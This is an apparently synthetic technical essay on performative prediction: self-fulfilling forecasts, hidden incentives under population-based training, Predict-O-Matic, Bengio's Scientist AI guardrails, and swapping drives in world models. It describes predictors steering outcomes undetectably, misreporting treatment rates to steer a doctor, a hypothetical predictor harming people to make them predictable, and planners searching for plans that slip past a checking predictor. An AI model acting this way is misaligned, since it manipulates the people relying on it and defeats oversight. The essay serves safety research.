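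A procedure that selects forecasts by their eventual loss will favor the 95% forecast, and therefore the run, solely because the run is easier to predict. If a low forecast calmed depositors enough to reduce the probability of a run to 1%, the loss would be 0.08 bits and the same procedure would favor calm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this example in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected loss, so scoring for accuracy does not favor the bank's survival.

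Such a score can even reward a forecast that is wrong. In a variant of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event's probability is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, with an expected squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 83% is too high, because the true probability is then only 77%, but its expected squared error is 0.183. The exaggerated forecast makes the event more certain, which here reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

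Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which an expert always does best by stating their true belief, provided that the forecast has no influence. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. No rule can do this for questions with more possible answers. When there are several accurate forecasts, the specially designed rules still favor one over another.

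### What training on a fixed record leaves out

These results concern a forecaster that looks for the best score while taking its own influence into account. Ordinary training doesn't do that. Let $L(p,q)$ be the expected loss of a forecast $p$ when the true probability is $q$, and let $q = f(p)$ because the forecast affects the outcome. If $f$ is smooth, the effect on the loss of a small change in the forecast has two parts:

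$$\frac{d}{dp}L\big(p,f(p)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}}_{\text{fit the data better}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\,f'(p)}_{\text{change the data}} .$$

Training on a fixed record uses only the first part, because the recorded outcomes stay the same whatever the model now predicts. Suppose the record comes from years before anyone published forecasts, and bank runs followed 10% of warnings about troubled banks. The model learns to predict 10%. Publishing that forecast raises the true probability to 20%, so the forecast is now too low. But training never compared the loss from a calm town with the loss from a panicking one, so it created no preference for panic.

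If engineers now retrain the model on the new outcomes, it moves to 20% and stays there. If the first record had come from a crisis in which 60% of warnings ended in a run, the model would have published 60%, caused runs 95% of the time and settled at 95% after retraining. Repeated training on data that the system influenced can therefore make it settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. Which forecast it settles on depends on the starting point, and it may well be the one with the higher loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the highest possible performative risk.

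Retraining can push outcomes in a particular direction if the system announces a single outcome instead of a probability. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that learns how often each outcome occurs and announces outcomes at those rates. In the bank example, a run follows 95% of "run" announcements and 20% of "no run" announcements. If the predictor announces runs with frequency $r$, they occur with frequency $0.95r + 0.2(1-r)$. With repeated retraining, the frequency rises from 0.2 to 0.35, then 0.46, and eventually settles at 0.8. Runs become common because "run" announcements come true more reliably than "no run" announcements, even though the learning rule doesn't account for the predictor's influence.

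Checking the forecasts against what happened would not reveal any of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true ones. To find the influence, engineers would have to compare places that received different forecasts, or places that received a forecast with places that did not.

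### Hidden incentives

Selection among deployed models can supply the preference that ordinary training lacks. Suppose engineers put ten forecasters in ten towns. Nine have settled on a 20% chance of a bank run and one on 95%. After 100 forecasts, the nine each have a total loss of about 72 bits, and the tenth has about 29. If the engineers copy the most accurate model to every town, they unintentionally spread bank runs, even though none of the forecasters represented a run as a goal.

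Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if some behavior would improve a system's score but the learning method does not lead the system to learn it. They asked whether changing only the learning method would reveal the incentive.

In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number stops the second from varying at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the learner's average squared error on the first number and removes the later variation in the second. Learners that used plain gradient descent kept their predictions near zero, as intended.

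Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The measure of performance stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often began to make less accurate predictions now so that later predictions would be easier, especially when selection was frequent.

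In the second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raised its reward by half a point at the current step but lowered it by a full point at the next. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should therefore defect. Population-based training again led to cooperation, and so did a second method that scored the agent on its total reward over several steps.

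Selection was not necessary. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though the experimenters had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the experiment shows that setting a learner to ignore future rewards does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

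They also simulated a news service with a system that predicted clicks. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the system's accuracy improved faster, while readers' interests changed more and the mix of readers changed faster. At equal accuracy, systems with population-based training caused more change than those without it only above 60% accuracy, so weak predictors apparently couldn't exploit the incentive.

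Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. The remedy mostly worked in the two small tests but failed in the news simulation. It would not help in the bank example either, because a forecast of 95% makes its own outcome predictable right away, whichever town the forecaster is in.

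These were very small systems, and the designers of the news simulation had built the influence on readers into it. Later work has mainly clarified when such incentives arise. Oesterheld and colleagues list several learning methods that lead to accurate forecasts without favoring those with low loss. All of these methods hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways the incentive could return. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition between companies might favor models whose forecasts come true. A model trained only on history might also generalize badly once it can influence events. Hudson's worst case is a predictor that harms or even kills people because doing so makes them easier to predict.

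### The Predict-O-Matic argument

In 2019 Abram Demski presented the problem as a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company has a machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about, and the characters argue over whether it will start making self-fulfilling prophecies. The worry can be put in four steps:

1. The machine's answers influence the world.
2. To be accurate, the machine must take that influence into account.
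3. An accurate answer is then one that comes true after the machine has given it.
4. Many questions have several such answers, so whatever picks between them is steering the world, even if nobody gave the machine a goal.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, disputes the second step. He argues that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, so a predictor might have information about a machine called Predict-O-Matic without giving it special treatment. The predictor also can't use its answer as an input before producing it. He compares this with a stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued, realizes that the column would make the price fall, and looks for a different column that would still be true after publication. In his view, a predictor would not by default have the extra machinery needed for that second search.

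Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that training tends to favor simple models. A predictor that needs a model of itself already contains its own prediction process, and reusing that process is simpler than learning a separate copy. Maxwell answered that the predictor would not necessarily recognize that process as itself.

Lukas Finnveden seems to have found the source of the disagreement, which is that he and Maxwell had different kinds of training in mind. Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, where the predictor can't affect the outcomes that determine its loss. Finnveden was imagining a machine that makes forecasts, waits to see what happens and learns from the result. If that training rewards forecasts for coming true, as reinforcement learning does, it will favor a machine that finds self-fulfilling answers, whether or not the machine has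 a concept of itself. Maxwell accepted this for reinforcement learning and said he had meant supervised learning.

Demski added that a machine and its user can arrive together at a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a man would drink coffee on 60% of mornings if left to himself, but on half of all mornings he does whatever the machine predicts. If it always predicts coffee, he drinks coffee on 80% of mornings. The new data make coffee an even safer prediction, and his habits become more regular without anyone intending it.

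A commenter called Bunthut pointed out that the fixed-record defense also has a gap. Suppose the predictor comes to believe that "the machine on the desk" always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it whether their digital records will survive. A low probability would lead them to switch to paper, which needs paperclips, and to neglect the digital copies. The predictor therefore expects the machine on the desk to give a low probability. Since the predictor is that machine, it gives a low probability, which proves accurate. The outcome confirms the belief, even though the predictor gets no reward for paperclips. It is hard to see why a predictor would arrive at this belief, but training on past data does not strictly rule it out.

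*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a more likely version for language models. A user who asks for a brilliant research paper from the future may get a prediction of what an AI would have written, and that AI could have its own aims. Even a correct prediction would then give the user text written as if to serve those aims.

### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to keep a predictor neutral is Scientist AI, proposed by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The program's founding paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that an agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals and few means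 to act.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden goals enter today's models in two ways. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that human raters like. Scientist AI has a separate measure against each.

Against imitation, the design distinguishes between what people say and what is true. If a bank manager writes "our bank is sound", the training data record as a fact only that the manager wrote it. Whether the bank is sound becomes a separate hypothesis, which the system must consider as a possible explanation for the statement. Suppose half of such banks are sound, and that managers claim soundness 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is not. A model that imitates managers will write "sound" 87.5% of the time. The probability that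 a bank is sound, given that its manager says so, is only

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} = 54\%.$$

Scientist AI is meant to give the second number. The manager's wish to prevent a run helps explain the statement, and the predictor can represent that wish without acting on it.

"Consequence-invariant" training is meant to avoid rewarding a predictor for the effects of its predictions. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model may depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, not on what happened after deployment. This rules out the selection that caused trouble in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating publication as an intervention. For example, it can estimate how likely a bank run is if the system publishes a 95% probability of one.

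A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. In the bank example, both 20% and 95% remain correct after publication, so the scaffold has to choose between them using rules that people wrote. It could choose 20% because that leads to fewer bank runs. This is a preference about the world, but people can inspect it in the code.

The scaffold also has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if it stayed silent. If the chance of a run is 20% without a published forecast, the log-odds are $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.4$. Publishing a forecast of 95% raises them to $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$, an increase of 4.3, so the guardrail would block the forecast at any threshold below 4.3.

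Even with neutral training, a predictor might turn out dangerous by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

When possible predictors are grouped by their training loss, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training can raise it at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

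Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a difficult harmful plan needs many coordinated errors. If a plan requires the predictor to wrongly approve 20 steps, and each error has an independent probability of 10%, the probability of all 20 errors is $10^{-20}$. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that has never seen data on some hazard could misjudge all 20 steps for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from the guarantee, along with deliberate misuse. The bound also covers only harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause, so preventing a bank run that one announcement can trigger depends on the guardrail.

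Several other assumptions still need support. The paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it. The proof assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior assumptions to steer the predictor. The paper also leaves open whether a network could contain knowledge that it can't express in sentences, and that questioning therefore wouldn't reveal.

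Deployment results may also enter the dataset for the next training run, so later predictors would learn from a world that earlier ones had influenced. Recording each published forecast as an intervention should help the next predictor separate the forecast's effect from everything else. But developers would have to avoid keeping whichever version had predicted best in the field, which would be hard for a company whose customers pay for accuracy.

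### Attaching a planner

Adding a planner avoids the simplest form of the bank-run problem, because the planner gets a separate forecast for each possible response. But it also gives a predictor that benefits from scoring well a new way to influence events, as Hudson explains with an example from Othman and Sandholm.

Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If a predictor gives both rates accurately, the doctor chooses A, and the predictor's average loss is 1 bit. If it instead predicts 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor chooses B, and the average loss falls to 0.81 bits. Nobody receives A, so the false prediction about it goes untested. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single predictor and a doctor who always picks the treatment that looks best.

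Training on a fixed record doesn't reward a world model for false predictions of this kind, but the planner affects what goes into the next record. If the model happens to underrate A, the agent stops using A, and retraining doesn't correct the mistake because the new records contain no examples of A. If engineers select the world model with the lowest error in daily use, they also favor models that steer the planner toward predictable actions. They could reduce these problems by testing all candidate models on the same recorded actions, or by having the agent occasionally try a random action where that is safe.

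Hudson proposes scoring each of two predictors by how much it outperforms the other. Steering the doctor toward an easier case helps both predictors equally, so it raises neither one's score. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action under this rule if both predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the original incentive.

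Scientist AI can also work with a planner. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and another layer allows the installation only if the estimated risks are below set limits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system may be an agent even though the predictor is not, and their guarantee does not cover the combined system.

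The planner also weakens the argument that dangerous errors are rare, because it searches through many plans. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, with independent errors. If the planner submits 1,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The planner can therefore get a harmful plan approved without intending to deceive, just by repeatedly proposing plans that score well on its drive.

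A second check with the same error rate would reduce the chance to 0.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. *AI Safety* therefore recommends adding controls that differ from the predictor and are at least partly independent of it. Two checks trained on the same data could easily share a blind spot, and a planner that searches widely enough would probably find it.

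## Can drives be swapped without changing the world model?

LeCun and Hawkins want engineers to train one world model and then choose or change the agent's drives. Biehl and colleagues showed that the equations of active inference allow such a swap. Training makes the swap harder because the world model learns from what the agent experiences, and some drive usually determines where the agent goes.

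Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for moving boxes and spends 95% of its time in a warehouse and 5% in a greenhouse. After training, its world model is wrong 1% of the time in the warehouse and 20% of the time in the greenhouse. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%, which satisfies its engineers. They then replace the reward for moving boxes with one for watering plants, and the robot now spends 90% of its time in the greenhouse. The same model is now wrong 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 18% of the time. The old drive was never part of the model's training objective and affected the model only through the data the robot collected.

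### Inside two trained networks

Champion and colleagues offer some evidence on how far this influence reaches. They looked inside two agents that differed only in their objective, the dSprites agent that sought only reward and the one that minimized expected free energy and got stuck on "down".

To compare two layers, Champion and colleagues fed them the same 5,000 examples and calculated a score called centered kernel alignment. The score is close to 1 if both layers represent the same examples as similar to each other, and close to 0 if the layers have little in common.

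When both agents always took the action with the best score, most of their layers were very similar. The critic's last layer differed, as expected, because it depends directly on the objective. The layers that output variances also differed. These variances measure the uncertainty in the encoder's estimate of the present state and in the transition network's prediction of the next one. The reward-seeking agent's transition network gave fairly low variances for every action, while the other agent's gave low variances only for "down" and very high ones for the other three.

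Two very different objectives produced nearly the same description of the pictures, so much of what a network learns about shapes and positions may be reusable when the drive changes. But a planner also has to predict the effects of its actions. If an engineer gave the free-energy agent's core a new drive to move squares to the left, the planner could predict little about what the action "left" does.

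The similarity is also weaker evidence for swapping than it looks. Centered kernel alignment ignores rotations of a network's internal representations, so a cost term written for one network could fail on another even if the two scored as perfectly similar. When the agents sometimes acted at random, the early layers of the free-energy agent's critic were much less similar to its encoder than the reward-seeking agent's were to its own. Champion and colleagues did not try moving a critic from one agent to the other.

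Champion and colleagues found that the reward-seeking agent solved the task best but had a poor world model. An agent that took only random actions never solved the task but learned the dynamics far better, judging by the image sequences its model generated. The researchers suggest that maximizing reward conflicts with learning a model of the world. If so, an engineer who wants a core for many drives would do better to collect the training data in some way other than pursuing one of them.

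### Exploring first and pursuing goals later

Random actions are enough when there are four moves and one shape on the screen, but they explore little of a larger world. If opening a door takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts, so its model learns almost nothing about the next room. This is why Byrnes expects a general learner to need curiosity, and probably a drive to pay attention to things like speech.

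The type of drive matters too. A critic in the comments on *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* cites Ring and Orseau's comparison of two agents with exactly opposite goals. The knowledge seeker wants to be surprised, and the accuracy seeker wants its predictions to be accurate. The critic says the accuracy seeker gathers a limited amount of information and then tries to remove sources of novelty, while the knowledge seeker keeps trying new things forever. A core trained with the accuracy seeker's drive would probably learn only a small, predictable part of the world well.

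In IC2, Rhinehart and colleagues partly separated exploration from the agent's main drive. An exploration policy was rewarded for visiting places where several versions of the world model disagreed, while a control policy pursued the main drive. Each policy learned only from its own experience, but the world model learned from both. To keep the program simple, Rhinehart and colleagues did not use the policies' training errors to update the world model. This kept the drives from shaping the world model through those errors, but the main drive could still shape it through the data the control policy collected.

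Since the exploration policy is a separate network, an engineer could delete it after training and leave the control policy as it was. Rhinehart and colleagues did not test this, but one reason to expect it to work in a stable world is that exploration becomes less useful as the model improves. The engineer would also have to make sure that the model covers what future drives will need, which is difficult if nobody has chosen those drives yet. If the world changes, the agent may have to start exploring again.

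### One core and many rewards

The best evidence that drives can be swapped comes from behavioral foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines these as agents that train in one environment without rewards and can then produce roughly optimal behavior for many rewards, with no further learning or planning.

They do this by learning where each way of behaving leads. For a policy $\pi$, the successor measure $M^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the expected number of future visits to each state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action under any reward $r$ is then a simple sum:

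$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)\, r(s').$$

Suppose a robot stands in a doorway. If it turns left, it will spend 6 of its next 10 steps in the kitchen, 3 in the hall and 1 in the workshop. If it turns right, the numbers are 1, 3 and 6. With a reward of 1 for each step in the kitchen, turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 1. If an engineer moves the reward to the workshop, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 6, and the robot can calculate this from the same step counts without learning anything new.

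A humanoid body has too many states for such a table. The usual solution, a forward-backward representation, gives each state a short list of numbers $B(s)$ and learns a matching list for each action, so that their product approximates the successor measure. To install a new drive, an engineer labels a sample of states with rewards and averages $r(s)B(s)$ over the sample. This average, $z$, selects one of the policies the network has already learned.

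Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used this method to build Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. It practiced for 30 million steps without task rewards, while a second network pushed its movements toward about 29 hours of recorded human motion. Tirinzoni and colleagues then gave it 45 rewards, 50 poses to reach and 990 new motions to copy. They compared it with specialist agents that they trained from scratch for each task:

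| Test | Specialists | Meta Motivo | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New motions copied | 94% | 83% | 84% |

Across all the tests, the standard version reached 73.4% of the specialists' performance. Switching to a new reward and carrying out the task took about 12 seconds. So one core can serve dozens of drives reasonably well, though not as well as a specialist.

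Fifty people who watched clips of both agents on the same tasks saw a smaller gap, judging that the two agents succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist more natural in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what to do with the arms, and Meta Motivo learned that from the recorded motions.

The core is therefore biased toward behavior that resembles its data. This could make the agent safer if the data show people behaving well, but it also makes some drives hard to satisfy. Meta Motivo did badly on movements unlike those in its recordings, such as movements on the ground, and sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way through a building or handle objects. *BFM-Zero* (2025), another humanoid model that accepts new tasks without retraining, also learns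 partly by imitating recorded motion.

### Which drives fit

According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the guarantee of optimal behavior covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features the network has learned. If those features don't distinguish the workshop from the hall, no choice of $z$ will make the robot prefer one to the other.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, calculate that the lists of numbers can represent the successor measures exactly only if each list has at least one number for every combination of state and action. A world with 100 states and 5 actions needs at least 500, and a continuous world needs infinitely many. With shorter lists, the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

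This could be dangerous if the reward that doesn't fit is a safety drive. The network would still return a $z$ and the robot would still move smoothly, but the robot would pursue the closest drive the features could express. Engineers could check for this before using a drive by measuring how well the features reproduce the rewards they assigned to the sample.

Describing forward-backward training as "without rewards" is also slightly generous. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free" because the network already trains on a range of possible tasks, represented by different values of $z$. Zheng and colleagues point out that this process is circular, since the representation and the policies depend on each other. They avoid the circularity by learning a representation only for the behavior that produced the data, then improving on that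 behavior in a single step. In small test problems, their method came 100,000 times closer to the correct representation. Across ten control tasks, it raised average performance on new rewards by 24%. So separating the core from the drives during training can help, although the behavior that collected the data then matters even more.

Some drives don't assign a reward to each state. For example, an agent might want to spend equal time in every room, or to match a whole distribution of outcomes, as in active inference. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss the best policy for such objectives, and proposes a variant that can handle them.

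Other drives are hard to write down in advance. If the reward is a user's approval, nobody can label a sample of states beforehand. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) proposes letting the agent try out policies it already knows, observe the rewards and narrow down the choice. This avoids retraining the core, but the agent has to act before it knows what is rewarded, so it might pull up people's plants before learning that they dislike it.

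### When a new drive leads where the model is wrong

Even the form of a drive can change what an active inference agent learns. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) placed agents in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and gave them four steps to reach the bottom right. The agents had to learn what each move does. Of the 256 possible plans, 6 reach the goal.

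Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds of preference, with ten agents each. A hard preference puts almost all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it out, with more on tiles near the goal. They tested both with and without goal shaping, which marks out a route by giving the agent a separate preference for every step.

Agents with hard, shaped goals did best and reached the corner every time from the eighth episode on. Those with soft, shaped goals learned more slowly and sometimes failed in later episodes. Without shaping, performance dropped sharply around episode 50, and after that at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most episodes. Soft goals then worked slightly better than hard ones.

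However, the successful agents learned less about the grid. These shaped agents mostly repeated one route, while the unshaped agents found all six and learned more about what their moves do. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path. The same should apply if an engineer moved the goal to another corner, though the experiment included neither change.

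Unshaped agents also sometimes rated plans that fail above plans that work. The reason lies in the risk term of expected free energy. Suppose the preference puts 92% on the goal tile and 1% on each of the other eight. An agent has learned that a certain plan visits three other tiles and then reaches the goal. Each of the three tiles adds $\ln(1/0.01) = 4.61$ nats of risk and the goal adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. The agent has hardly ever tried a second plan and thinks that it could be on any of the nine tiles at each step. Each step then adds

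$$\tfrac{1}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.92} + \tfrac{8}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.01} = 1.91 \text{ nats},$$

for a total of 7.6. The agent gives the plan it knows nothing about a better score than the one it knows will work. Goal shaping prevents this, because the preference then follows the route and the familiar plan's risk falls to about 0.3.

Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents penalized plans whose course they couldn't predict, and they chose each move by adding up the support for it across all the plans. Trying an unfamiliar plan also taught them where it leads. Learning this way does little harm in a grid with nine tiles, but a robot that tried it near a staircase could fall.

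Planners that maximize reward have a related problem, because choosing the plan with the highest predicted score favors plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner considers 100 plans that are all worth nothing. For 50 plans in familiar territory, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. For the other 50, in unfamiliar territory, it is 2. On average, the highest predicted score will be about 0.45 among the familiar plans and about 4.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan, whose value the model predicts poorly. A new drive makes this more likely, because it gives high scores to places the agent had no reason to visit under the old drive.

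Tirinzoni and colleagues ran a standard planner on a learned model of the humanoid, and it did poorly on all the tasks they tried. With access to the real simulator, the same planner earned an average reward of 178.5, more than the standard Meta Motivo. Errors in the learned model are the most likely explanation for the difference, though the experiment did not show which errors affected the planner.

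Agents that don't plan can make similar mistakes. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on a fixed record can lead a network to misjudge actions that the record doesn't contain. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested a version of this by training a second agent on all 30 million steps that Meta Motivo had recorded. Despite having the same data, the second agent performed much worse than Meta Motivo, which had been able to try actions during training and learn from the ones that failed.

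IC2's measure of disagreement between models could help here. An engineer would reward the agent for going where the models disagree while the core is learning, then, after a change of drive, penalize plans to go there. But a strong penalty would keep the agent in places the old drive had led it to, so it might achieve very little under the new drive.

### Kulveit's objection

The obstacles to swapping so far have been gaps in what the core knows. Jan Kulveit raises a deeper objection in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, where he argues that in a mind built on prediction it is "hardly possible to disentangle" beliefs and motivations. A motive such as hunger or a wish for status can affect the world only through the layers of the generative model, which are full of beliefs. In his example, a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring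 them about, because this reduces prediction error. It would be hard to say whether that person has a gloomy belief or a destructive goal.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit thinks evolution first built simple control systems for things like body temperature and later connected a general predictor to them. The predictor learns, for instance, that a person going out in cold weather will be wearing a jacket. That belief then works as a goal and makes the person pick one up. Over a lifetime, a few fixed drives can produce a huge number of such beliefs, including that there will be shops in the city.

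A drive would be hard to remove from an agent that acts to fulfil predictions about its own actions. Suppose such a robot has put on its protective cover on 95 of 100 cold mornings and expects to do so again. An engineer then deletes its drive to stay warm. Going out uncovered would still carry $\ln(1/0.05) = 3.0$ nats of surprise, against 0.05 for putting the cover on, so the robot would keep putting it on. In LeCun's architecture, the world model takes actions as inputs and doesn't need to predict them, so a planner would stop putting the cover on as soon as doing so no longer reduced the cost function. The old drive could still survive in the fast policy that imitates past plans, or in a critic that nobody has retrained.

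Kulveit also thinks the timing of a drive matters. Human drives are present from birth and influence everything a person learns, whereas developers train a language model first and then try to "patch it". He considers this patching much shallower. Filan had pointed out that people can remove the safety training of very large models for less than $100. This suggests that drives added late are easy to swap, but it also means that anyone with access to the model can remove a good one.

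In the comments on his essay, he gives a 95% probability to the idea that brains work by predicting their sensory input, but only 60% to active inference as their basic design. The critic replied there that some versions of active inference can reproduce ordinary utility maximization exactly, so a predictive design doesn't have to mix beliefs with goals. That seems right for an artificial agent whose preferences are stored in a separate file. But it doesn't settle what happens after long training, when the agent's model has learned to predict that the agent will act as it has before.

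### A test that would separate the views

Engineers could test these views by exchanging drives and watching what changes. With the delivery robot, the experiment might go as follows:

1. Train one core with the drive for boxes, one with the drive for plants and one with exploration alone.
2. Make two copies of each core, freeze one and let the other keep learning.
3. Give the box-trained cores the drive for plants and the plant-trained cores the drive for boxes. Try both drives on the cores trained by exploration.
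4. Measure each core's prediction errors on the same set of recorded actions, and again in the places the robot now visits. Compare its behavior with that of a robot that had the new drive from the start.

If missing data is the only obstacle, the frozen box-trained core should do badly in the greenhouse and well wherever it has had enough training. The copy that keeps learning should catch up. Cores trained on identical recordings should work equally well with either drive, regardless of which one the designers intended.

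If Kulveit is right about such agents, the robot should keep some of its old habits even in places it predicts accurately. It might go on fetching boxes that no longer earn anything, and further learning might not fix this, since each trip would confirm the robot's expectation that it fetches boxes. The result would be clearer with every drive removed, because a robot with a planner would then have no reason to choose boxes over anything else, while one that acts on its predictions would keep fetching them.

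Kulveit's critic proposed another experiment on animals that would be easier to run on a robot. The experimenters ask the robot to raise its arm as high as possible and tell it that the arm is at 40 centimeters when it is at 60. Then they correct the reading. A robot driven only to maximize height will keep raising its arm, but one driven to make its predictions come true may first lower it toward 40.

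Published experiments only partly test whether drives can be swapped without changing the world model. Tirinzoni et al. attached many rewards to a core that was already trained, but they had trained it on a broad mixture of tasks, so no single earlier drive could have left traces in it. Champion et al. and Torresan et al. varied the drive during training but never swapped it afterward.

The internal code of the copy that keeps learning may drift, so the experimenters should also attach a harm detector to each core. They could then check throughout the test that each detector still recognizes a set of plans people have labelled harmful.
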